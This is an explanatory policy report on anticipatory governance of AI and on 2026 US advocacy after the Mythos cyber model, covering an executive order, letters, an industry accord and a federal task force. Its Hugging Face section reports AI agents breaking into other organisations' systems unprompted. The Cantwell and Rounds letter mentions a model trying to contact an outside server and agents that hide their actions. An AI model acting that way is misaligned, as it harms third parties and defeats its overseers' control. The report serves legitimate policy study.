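# Preparing AI Policy for More Capable Systems: How Advocates Have Tried, and What Early Efforts Have Changed

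## What is anticipatory governance, and why is it hard to act early?

Anticipatory governance is the practice of preparing rules, institutions and knowledge for a technology's foreseeable effects before they occur. In artificial intelligence (AI), it can mean a law that requires developers to test future models, or a government laboratory that hires evaluators before there are dangerous models to evaluate. It differs from faster regulation, because an agency can respond to a harm within days without having foreseen it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) emphasizes timing, arguing that governments have to steer a technology before infrastructure, debts and working routines fix its path.

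People who want governments to prepare for much more capable AI can seldom start with that subject, because legislators mostly take up problems they already have. For AI in 2026, that has mainly meant cybersecurity. Whether a debate that starts with cybersecurity can also lead to preparation for later systems depends partly on how policy is made and partly on a long-standing difficulty in governing any new technology.

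### Two origins of the idea

Leon Fuerth, national security adviser to US Vice President Al Gore, came to anticipatory governance through his work in government. In *Foresight and anticipatory governance*, Fuerth (2009) recalled that the end of the Cold War had removed the threat around which Washington organised its foreign policy. In January 2000, Gore took a list of slower dangers to the UN Security Council, including networked terrorism, new pandemic diseases and environmental breakdown. Fuerth suggested the name "forward engagement", echoing NATO's forward deployment, for the effort to recognise such dangers while they were still small and mobilise sooner. In *Anticipatory Governance Practical Upgrades*, Fuerth and Faber (2012) trace their use of the term "anticipatory governance" to a December 2008 email in which a former student discussed Indian intelligence after the Mumbai attacks.

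Their proposal has three parts. Analysts study alternative futures and feed the results into decisions as officials make them. Agencies plan and budget together around a mission instead of separately by department. A feedback system then compares what a policy did with what its makers expected, so that officials can correct it midway. Fuerth and Faber designed the system to need little money and only existing presidential authority, because they doubted that Congress would pass a well-designed reform. The next president could therefore drop it without going through Congress.

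The academic version of anticipatory governance grew out of research on nanotechnology. Barben, Fisher and colleagues (2008), in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*, built it on foresight, public engagement and the integration of social with technical research. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, defined it as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". Foresight means describing several plausible futures for people to debate. Engagement means involving members of the public, for instance through citizens' panels, and integration means having social scientists work alongside laboratory researchers. Guston adds that these activities depend on one another. A citizens' panel needs a described future to discuss, and researchers who want to take account of public values need a way to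 learn what they are.

Guston firmly distinguishes anticipation from prediction. He traces the word "anticipation" to Latin roots meaning to take something into possession beforehand, so it has more to do with being ready than with predicting correctly. He also wants to widen a debate that tends to offer only two options, going ahead or imposing a ban. Licences, liability rules, technical standards, testing regimes, treaties and codes of conduct all fall between the two, as do most of the AI proposals that advocates now put to legislators.

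The two versions differ on who should do the anticipating. Fuerth wanted a better-equipped White House, while Guston wanted scientists and the public to share the work. People working on AI policy have inherited this disagreement, usually without noticing it. For example, a classified government test of a new model fits Fuerth's version far better than Guston's.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, set out the standard account of the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, firms and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary of the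 early stage: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, went from being hard to predict to being widely used within about three years. In mid-2022, many people thought that real competence in language required human-level general intelligence, according to an essay on anticipating AI's effects from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a centre for research on free speech. A legislator writing rules for chatbots then would have had little information to work from. By 2025, according to the essay's figures, 400 million people a month were using OpenAI's products, and Microsoft and Amazon had put such models into office software and home assistants. The risks had become much easier to describe, but any rule that changed how the models worked now affected all those products and their users.

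Slow lawmaking makes the dilemma worse. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs the dilemma with the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. It also notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment.

Collingridge proposed a remedy for the dilemma, but it is less well known than his diagnosis. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers constantly cite the dilemma but rarely engage with the rest of his argument. Collingridge put little faith in better forecasts and advised societies to prefer decisions they could reverse. He recommended keeping several technical options open, favouring small units over large ones, and choosing the option with low fixed costs where nobody can tell what correcting a mistake would cost. He saw long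 lead times, large unit size, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs that a technology would be hard to correct.

Collingridge used energy planning to show why he distrusted forecasts. Planners assume generous growth in demand, just in case, and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks correct. He called this the hedging circle. People who plan for powerful AI by assuming it will arrive similarly risk helping to bring it about.

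Governments can respond to the dilemma in two ways, which call for different policies. They can try to learn more at the start, through foresight, testing and mandatory disclosure, or they can try to stay able to change course later, through rules that officials can revise and commitments they can undo. Anticipatory governance as Guston describes it leans towards early learning, although Fuerth's feedback system belongs with the second approach. Neither approach settles how the people a technology affects can gain influence over firms and experts who are already influential, a question Genus and Stirling also find open in Collingridge's own work.

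### Objections to acting on what has not happened

Some critics reject trying to anticipate future AI at all. The Knight Institute essay, which defends anticipation, divides their objections into moral and epistemic ones. The moral objection is that taking future AI seriously lends credibility to companies' marketing and draws attention away from people whom existing systems already harm. Critics also object on epistemic grounds that forecasters tend to infer a technology's social results directly from its internal properties, as if institutions and users had no effect on them. The essay lists past failures of this kind, including early claims that the internet would inevitably shut people into echo chambers and that synthetic content would by itself destroy democratic institutions.

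The essay responds that analysts should identify features of plausible near-term systems that would make particular harms more or less likely under present institutions, a more modest task than predicting how things will turn out. It calls the limit of this method the technological horizon, the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know now. It argues that early action makes the most sense where progress is fast, the gap between discovery and mass use could be short, outcomes vary widely between good and bad, and someone has a way to influence them.

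AI meets most of those conditions fairly clearly, but the length of the gap between discovery and use is disputed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new technologies take a long time to become working products, which would let governments wait longer. The essay responds that a software update can deliver a new model to billions of people. Both can be true. A hospital may take years to reorganise its work around a tool that a student or a criminal can use the day it is released, and for cybersecurity that immediate use matters more.

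A harder problem is whether radically transformative AI falls within the range that anticipatory methods can cover. If it doesn't, those methods give little help with the systems that most worry advocates of anticipatory governance.

### Framing and policy windows

Four terms recur in arguments about those systems. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better ones, and people call it recursive self-improvement when each improvement helps produce the next. Preemption, a term from US law, means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. A weak federal statute can therefore leave less regulation in force than before.

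Few legislators take office worried about any of these. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European specialists in AI policy in mid-2024. Even in that group, several wrote that near- and mid-term risks to society concerned them more than long-term risks to human existence. Advocates of preparation therefore have reason to begin with something else, and whatever they choose frames the issue.

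Framing means presenting an issue as one kind of problem rather than another. For example, legislators might treat a model that can find and exploit software flaws as a cybersecurity problem. The obvious responses are then to patch the software and restrict access to the model, with a security agency in charge. If legislators instead treat the model as a sign that AI systems are acquiring abilities nobody planned, they focus on what developers test for and who checks the results.

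The wording of a definition can shape policy without anyone noticing. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI, notes that even a neutral-sounding definition singles out one feature of a technology as the important one. It cites research by Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers favour definitions based on technical function, while policymakers favour comparisons with human performance. Krafft and colleagues suggest that this preference may incline policymakers towards future threats, though this is conjecture. Definitions have a more certain effect in law, where they determine what a statute covers and what an agency has authority to do.

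Timing also affects whether a proposal passes. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three streams that run through a government more or less independently. They are the problems officials feel they must address, the proposals specialists have been refining for years, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and changes of personnel. Most proposals make no progress most of the time. Occasionally a disaster or a new administration brings the streams together and opens a policy window, a short period in which an idea that previously had no chance can pass. The successful advocates Kingdon described had their proposal ready beforehand and attached it to whichever problem came along. A known weakness of his account is that observers often recognise a window only after a policy has passed through it.

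It does explain the appeal of cybersecurity. Specialists support proposals about loss of control, but there has been no event that most legislators recognize as an example of the problem. Cyberattacks already have victims, and cybersecurity has established agencies and a budget. An executive order signed on 2 June 2026 also singled out models by their cyber capabilities. A government that learns to test models for hacking skill acquires staff, secure computers and working relationships with developers, which it could later use to address other dangers. Starting with a present harm also weakens the objection that anticipatory governance neglects current problems.

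An emergency that creates an opportunity for new policy can also distract officials from preparing for later problems. Fuerth, who spent eight years in the White House, described "furious improvisation" there, with the crisis of the day pushing longer-term questions aside. Officials in that position want to solve the immediate problem, and they may well accept an advocate's account of the present threat but leave out everything about the next one. For example, a rule that applies only to models with dangerous hacking skills could fail to cover a system that is mainly good at AI research.

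### Five outcomes

Claims that an early effort "worked" can refer to quite different things.

1. **Attention:** officials discuss the issue, hold hearings on it or ask for briefings.
2. **Proposed text:** a bill, amendment or draft order contains the idea in words that could take effect.
3. **Enacted law:** the text acquires legal force.
4. **Implementation:** an agency has the people and money to apply the law, and those it covers change what they do.
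5. **Effect on risk:** harm becomes less likely, or less severe, than it would otherwise have been.

Different people control each of these, which is the main reason one does not lead to the next. A legislator's aide can arrange a hearing, but passing a bill takes a majority, and the agency that must carry out the law may have had no part in the hearing or the vote.

Officials may ignore even good forecasts, or approve of recommendations without acting on them. The US National Intelligence Council publishes long-range forecasts that sometimes draw on the work of hundreds of scholars, but Fuerth judged that they had made little impression on officials in the executive branch. That is one insider's impression, although he was well placed to form it. The recommendations in the OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* include early assessment of technologies and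 regulation that can adapt. Ministers welcomed the framework in April 2024, according to the OECD conference programme *Shaping technology development through anticipation and governance*, but this does not oblige any government to draft anything.

Drafted bills often fail to become law, too. According to a history of American foresight in the National Academy of Public Administration's *Standing Panel News*, the Critical Trends Assessment Act would have created a federal office to study trends and alternative futures over the next 20 years. The office was never created. For laws that do pass, specialists surveyed by Ojanen and colleagues agreed that the durability of European AI rules would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on scope or technical detail. The panel was small and included very few people from industry, so this is informed opinion rather than measurement.

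A policy can be implemented diligently and still do little to reduce the danger. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it defined at first as machines capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed. The Institute for Law & AI reports that officials revised the threshold six times within a decade, while the controls became steadily worse at keeping computing power from US adversaries. The policy succeeded as enacted law and, for a while, in its implementation.

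The order is not fixed either, since risk can fall without any law. The Knight Institute essay says that discrimination by decision-making algorithms has so far been less severe than early warnings might have led people to fear, and it credits the researchers who gave those warnings. That may be right, but the essay doesn't compare this outcome with what would have happened if the researchers had kept quiet. Every claim about the fifth outcome has the same problem, because the record looks the same whether a harm was prevented or was never going to happen.

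## How have advocacy groups tried to widen the debate over AI and cybersecurity?

The 2026 debate in the United States began on 7 April, when the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99 percent of these were still unpatched that day. Anthropic withheld the model from the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small number of technology companies and financial institutions so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

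The first official responses to Mythos dealt with hacking and software patches. Several advocacy groups saw Mythos as an early case of a broader problem, since a later model could be just as good at designing pathogens or doing AI research. They wanted whatever the government built for Mythos to work for those cases too. Over the next eight months, they tried to get this broader approach into an executive order and then into legislation.

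### An order that covers only cyber capabilities

By mid-May the White House had drafted an executive order, a presidential instruction to federal agencies, under which AI developers could volunteer to let the government test their models before others receive them. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that officials from several departments had spent weeks negotiating the wording. Kahn put the testing period at up to 90 days, whereas SiliconANGLE (2026) described a draft that asked for at least 90. A company could meet a 90-day maximum by handing over its model a week before launch, but a 90-day minimum would require it to finish the model three months before selling it.

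Trump called off the signing of the order on 21 May, while company executives were travelling to Washington for the ceremony. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI adviser in March, had phoned him to object. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also phoned to object. Semafor reported that they found allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. According to press accounts that Kahn cites, Sacks feared that the voluntary review would become a licence in practice and slow down new models, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China.

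Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted". "Doomer" is a mocking word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. The draft concerned security testing, but opponents still attacked it by linking it to people with larger fears. Starting from cybersecurity therefore gives advocates only limited protection against being dismissed as doomers.

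Both the industry and the president's supporters were divided. Anthropic and OpenAI favoured the draft. More than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter from the conservative group Humans First urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI's risks to human survival, published a poll of Republican voters the day after the cancellation. Of those polled, 79 percent favoured government testing before release, and 87 percent favoured a power to block models that threaten national security. The Institute has an interest in the result, and voters who approve of testing in a poll may not care much about it.

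Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, in private on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process in which the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. The NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold, and those become "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and choose those partners with officials. The partners can receive the model well before the public does. Under a final clause, the section cannot be read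 as authorizing mandatory licensing.

Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations judged in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* that the signed order cut the review period but otherwise kept much of the May draft's structure. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), citing one unnamed source, reports that Sacks shortened the window, limited the order to advanced models and kept it voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. If this account is right, the clearest outside influence on the final text came from an opponent of the first draft. *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), from the conservative site NewsBusters, reports that Sacks then praised the order because it expressly ruled out an "FDA for AI". Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had floated that idea in May, comparing AI review to the Food and Drug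 Administration's approval of medicines.

The White House defended the order as a balance between innovation and security. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), the White House contrasted its own work "hand-in-hand with American industry" with a top-down approach under President Biden. Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, objected that companies could still decide for themselves when to release powerful models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways a dangerous model could escape review: a major developer could decline to take part, officials could draw the criteria narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the problem. The order also provided no new funding.

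The government soon went beyond its voluntary scheme. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), less than two weeks after the signing the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. Officials lifted both restrictions at the end of June. The administration had just disclaimed licensing, yet it stopped two products without an agreed process, which was closer to what Sacks said he feared than anything in the May draft.

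On the Monday after the 1 August deadline, the White House announced that the voluntary framework was complete. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but officials would not describe its contents. Three sources later told Axios that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials widened the framework beyond cyber capabilities. The order directs officials to measure those capabilities and mentions no others.

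### Asking for a wider order

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published detailed requests both before and after the signing. In mid-May, Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* urged the White House to look "beyond the Mythos moment". Most of its ten recommendations concerned ordinary security, such as protecting model weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run a copy of the model. The list also included several requests that would matter more for later systems.

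Some advocacy groups wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, to examine loss of control and the automation of AI research. They asked Congress to give CAISI a legal mandate and at least $84 million a year. They proposed federal accreditation for independent evaluators and a reserve corps of experts with security clearances whom the government could call up in an emergency. They also wanted CAISI's work to cover models that companies use only internally. Companies usually use their most capable systems internally first and sometimes never release them. CAISI's agreements appeared to cover only models meant for the public, so the government might never test the strongest ones.

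IAPS returned to several of these points on the day the order was signed. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a set of reactions collected by Rosen and O'Brien, Theo Bearman argued that the NSA should also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and the ability to speed up AI research, when it designates a covered model. Joe O'Brien asked the NSA to include internal models regardless of what their developers plan to do with them. The order's wording makes that difficult because its access period runs up to a planned release, and some internal models may never have one. The order also mentions models "under development", so a willing company could still raise such a model with the government, but nothing would prompt it to do so.

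Bearman also wanted outside evaluators to have a role and longer access, because some had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. IAPS welcomed the order, and its staff described the cyber provisions as foundations to build on, which let them make all these requests without opposing the White House.

Other groups wanted the order to have more force. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) that Congress should make the protections mandatory. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, took the same position. The previous September, seven months before Mythos, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill to create compulsory reviews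 in the Energy Department. Making Executive Order 14409 mandatory would not extend it to a model whose main strength was biology, and broadening it would not reach a developer who refused to take part unless it was also mandatory.

Vinh Nguyen, the other Council on Foreign Relations contributor, argued that very few people can evaluate these systems and that a definition covering too many models would exhaust them. He also thought that AI companies "tend to see existential risk in every corner" and lack the experience to judge which risks anyone can act on. Still, he wanted review to cover more than hacking, and included autonomous operations and scientific reasoning among the relevant abilities. His disagreement with IAPS is therefore mostly about how much a small staff can take on at once.

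Leicht and Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace make the strongest argument for preparing early for other dangers. They point out that Mythos was comparatively easy to handle because companies with private access could find and patch flaws within weeks. Vaccines, disease surveillance and stocks of protective equipment take much longer to prepare, so a government that waits for a biological counterpart to Mythos will have lost most of the time it needed. They add that no one can recall an open model, whose weights anyone can download, after its release.

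The IAPS memo is unlikely to have supplied the order's basic design, because officials had already been negotiating for weeks when it appeared. IAPS says the order advances several of its recommendations, and both documents include defensive cyber tools, information sharing and more specialist hiring. But where IAPS had a distinctive preference, the order mostly differed from the memo. Rosen and Covino wanted the intelligence director's office to act as the central hub for AI risk information and CAISI to do more of the testing. The order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws and the NSA in charge of designating models. It does not mention CAISI, though CAISI's parent agency has a consulting role.

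A letter from members of Congress offers firmer evidence that a policy memo can influence lawmakers. On 13 May, 35 House members from both parties wrote to the National Cyber Director, mainly about how to handle a surge of newly discovered software flaws. They cited Operation Patchlight, a plan for using AI to find and fix such flaws that the Institute for Progress, another think tank, had published in August 2025. The plan was ready before the surge, which fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. The members also asked for a process to detect when models reach new thresholds in weapons assistance or AI research, including the development of successor models. The order that followed covered patch coordination but not this wider monitoring.

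### After the Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI had not intended this. Within weeks, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into other organisations during tests.

Until this attack, the debate had been about misuse, meaning what a criminal or a hostile state could do with a powerful model. Now legislators had to consider a system that had attacked somebody with no malicious user behind it. This was still a cyberattack, with a victim and familiar investigators, but it was also much closer to what specialists mean by loss of control. Because it happened before the model was released, it made IAPS's June argument about internal models easier to explain. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* called the attack a "warning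 shot" and gave Congress questions to ask the whole industry.

The political response took time to build. On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and other House members asked Speaker Mike Johnson for immediate public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. More lawmakers responded in the second week of September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, warned in a widely shared statement that the company and its competitors were building systems they would be unable to control. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a republished Wall Street Journal article, describes dozens of lawmakers promoting proposals. Hawley announced that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a new federal regulator, and Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing on AI risks. Senator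 Amy Klobuchar was working on a bill about nuclear and biological threats, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, had expressed some hope for it.

Klobuchar's bill suggests that the debate had moved beyond hacking, but the timing makes it hard to say why. The bill came roughly two months after the attack and only days after Coxon's warning. Congress had also just returned from its summer break, when little legislation advances whatever the news. Perhaps the attack provided the evidence and the resignation prompted people to discuss it. The policy adviser Sam Silverman told the Journal that most politicians were hearing from an AI researcher for the first time.

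Departing staff have credibility that advocacy groups lack, because they have seen the work from inside and appear to give something up by leaving. Opponents therefore attacked Coxon's independence. Cruz and Sacks shared posts with questions about whether he had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI destroying civilisation, some of which have ties to Anthropic staff. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

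Groups also tried to show that concern about AI crossed political lines. The Future of Life Institute organised the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in mid-September. Its advertised speakers, according to Common Dreams (2026), included Sanders, Bannon, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the economist Daron Acemoğlu and the president of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation. At the assembly, Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI development until a new regulator was working, and for a complete ban on superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human. Casar said he had at times held back for fear of sounding alarmist and would no longer do so. Their approach was nearly the opposite of IAPS's, which had limited itself to measures an administration hostile to regulation might accept.

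On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals sent a letter to the leaders of the Senate, which Americans for Responsible Innovation hosted. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies signed alongside groups that work only on AI safety. The signatories began with the summer's incidents and the accounts of whistleblowers, and went on to argue that advanced AI poses catastrophic and plausibly existential risks. They had three main demands:

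- The government, and not the companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards.
- Independent evaluators should audit advanced models and their development, and audits should be mandatory.
- Congress should set a minimum that states may exceed, without trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

The last demand was aimed at the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would have overridden certain state AI laws for three years. State lawmakers had protested to Congress against this preemption in June.

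Ten House members from both parties released their own letter the same day. Common Dreams reports that they called the Hugging Face attack a turning point and urged congressional leaders to advance legislation on "AI oversight, security, and transparency". They based their case on national security and critical infrastructure, and their demands were less specific than the coalition's.

Two of the ten, Obernolte and Trahan, had introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, soon after the attack. The bill would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The sponsors had started work on it before the attack. They developed it as part of the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen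 Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and that draft was already public in early June. The attack may still have improved the bill's chances.

It may have changed who was willing to sign a letter together. On 4 June, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) rejected the Obernolte and Trahan draft as inadequate. But two of the Democrats behind that statement, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, joined Obernolte and Trahan in the September letter. This is only modest evidence of agreement, because a general call to legislate is much easier to support than a specific draft.

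### Access, money and the case against regulation

Advocates organise public letters and assemblies because they lack a better way to influence policy. A chance to help with drafting is usually more valuable, and here companies had more of that access than advocates did. The White House briefed leading developers on the May draft, and Sacks attended official briefings on it although he no longer held the post. Three companies commented on the August framework before it was final. The White House then invited selected firms, including the chipmaker Nvidia, to staff-level meetings while safety advocates, legislators and allied governments were still waiting to learn what the framework contained.

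Advocates had better access in Congress. The House Democrats' AI commission said in June that it had spent months working with civil society organisations, industry, labour and academics. Sanders's briefing offered another way to reach legislators, through a colleague. Neither fact shows whose wording ended up in a bill or whether the briefing changed any votes.

The difference in money was probably larger. Industry political groups were spending tens of millions of dollars on elections, on top of lobbying, advertising and events, according to the Journal article. They generally favoured one-sided races and sometimes cancelled each other out, according to the same article, so the totals may overstate their effect. Opponents of the industry had some money too. In early December, a group called Irreplaceable launched a seven-figure campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s,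 to halt all frontier AI development, according to an Associated Press article published by WPXI.

Companies also wanted to use the moment. In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote, "The AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it." OpenAI and others publicly welcomed oversight but at times privately warned against measures they considered too burdensome. Taylor Budowich, who leads Innovation Council Action, a group that supports Trump's AI agenda, rejected the safety argument altogether, calling the push for regulation and liability "naked political activism".

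Johnson based his own opposition on expertise, saying in a television interview that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the developers to write the rules and that any regulation had to be a partnership with them. He has a point about technical detail, but Congress routinely leaves that to agencies, as the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would do with the Energy Department. Lawmakers can make tests compulsory without designing them. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and he repeatedly called the warnings a hoax.

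The more serious objection is that review slows American companies while Chinese ones catch up. Leicht and Phillips-Robins accept that a licensing regime could do this, but they answer that governments without prepared options tend to overreact in a crisis, and cite the sudden June ban on Mythos. If they are right, even people who dislike regulation have reason to support developing tests and expertise in advance. The ban does show that refusing to plan for intervention did not prevent it, but one episode is weak evidence for a general rule, particularly as the new order's process did not yet exist when officials imposed the ban.

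### The accord and the task force

At the end of September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether their systems behave as designed, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. They also promised to work on preventing their tools from breaking into other systems, clearly in response to the summer's incidents.

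The agreement came 13 days after the coalition letter and includes a weaker version of one of the letter's central ideas. The coalition had asked for mandatory audits because it did not trust commitments that companies could limit themselves. Trump described his preferred approach as "self-policing". The letter could have contributed to the agreement, but there are at least two other plausible causes. The attacks had embarrassed the companies that signed, and some of those companies had already voluntarily promised greater transparency, as the letter acknowledged.

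On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. The other leaders came from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. The group is to consult public interest and religious organisations as well as companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days, until early February 2027, to assess risks, examine existing law and recommend what the government should do. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), drawing on Reuters, adds that the group will look at how companies report AI-related breaches and other incidents.

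Clayton had settled some questions before the review began. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he rejected a pause and argued that existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with harm from AI. He compared his plans to the history of aviation, in which the government promoted flying and safety together. Casar had used aviation to argue the opposite, saying that the government would never let an aircraft fly if it did not obey its pilots. The comparison fits Casar's argument better, because aviation regulators approve an aircraft design before it carries passengers, whereas product liability mostly works after somebody has suffered harm.

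Five days before announcing the Force, Trump had also ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents. Sanders and Casar had introduced a bill that same month to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning a possible future system beyond human control. In the government's usage, the term now includes existing systems such as customer service chatbots. The case for preparing early depends on the distinction between present and future systems, which the new usage makes harder to express.

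### Back to cyber defence

On 17 November Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton with requests for the Force. Cantwell was the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. Rounds, a Republican, chaired a subcommittee on cybersecurity and co-chaired the Senate's AI caucus. The senators cited old flaws that AI had recently found in PHP, a programming language used by millions of websites; unauthorised agents in bank customers' accounts; a series of attacks in Japan; and a Chinese model's attempt to contact an outside server.

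The senators' requests all concerned cyber defence. They wanted AI tools to find and repair weaknesses in widely used software, security standards for the agents that do this work, and a national competition to shorten the time between discovering a flaw and fixing it. The request for standards touches on loss of control, since the senators worried about agents that exceed their instructions or hide what they have done, but they raised this only for agents used in defence. They did not mention biological weapons, automated AI research, models kept inside companies, or testing before release.

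Cantwell and Rounds cited Operation Patchlight, as the House members had in May. The cyber proposal had therefore reached both chambers, six months apart, but the Senate letter did not include the broader monitoring proposed in the House letter. Two letters by different people cannot establish a trend, and both senators could pursue other AI measures elsewhere. Even so, these two well-placed legislators wrote after the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's warning and the September campaigns. That they still treated AI agents as a subject for better patching and monitoring suggests that a dramatic cyber incident doesn't by itself lead officials to prepare for other dangers.

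By early December, Democrats were preparing to take control of Congress in January. Several bills and drafts were circulating, but there was no agreement on which ideas should become law. The table lists the main requests and the status of each.

| Request and who made it | Adopted by early December 2026? | Could incidents or other actors explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release (Humans First, Future of Life Institute) | Partly. Executive Order 14409 allows voluntary access for up to 30 days. | Yes. Mythos prompted the order, Anthropic and OpenAI backed the draft, and CAISI already tested models voluntarily. |
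| Mandatory review (Americans for Responsible Innovation, Alliance for Secure AI, Hawley and Blumenthal) | No. Officials blocked two companies' models temporarily in June, without a standing requirement. | The June restrictions followed fears about cyberattacks. Sacks reportedly helped keep the order voluntary. |
| Coverage of weapons risks and automated AI research (IAPS; 35 House members asked for monitoring) | Not in the order. The framework is secret. | Klobuchar's planned bill on nuclear and biological threats gained attention after Coxon's warning. |
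| Coverage of models used only inside companies (IAPS) | No explicit coverage. Developers may volunteer models under development. | The July incident strengthened the argument but did not change the order. |
| Independent evaluators or auditors (IAPS, the September coalition) | Partly. Companies promised outside audits in the voluntary accord. | Yes. The summer's incidents and earlier company commitments are both plausible causes. |
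| Binding standards set by government (the September coalition) | No. Bills and drafts were pending. | The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that predates the July incident. |
| No weakening of state law (the September coalition, state lawmakers) | Congress had not agreed on preemption. | Yes. Deadlock in Congress produces the same result as successful advocacy. |
| A legal mandate and more money for CAISI (IAPS) | Not in the order, which gave the leading roles to other agencies. | Departments had competed for control of testing before the signing. |
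| A reserve corps and wider hiring of AI specialists (IAPS) | Partly. The order expands hiring of cybersecurity specialists only. | Yes. The government already needed cyber staff to respond to Mythos. |
| Help with finding and patching software flaws (Institute for Progress, IAPS, House members) | Yes, in the order's clearinghouse and defensive programmes. | Yes. Mythos had exposed thousands of unpatched flaws. |
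| A pause, or a ban on superintelligence (Sanders, Casar, Irreplaceable) | No. Clayton rejected a pause. | Nothing to explain. |

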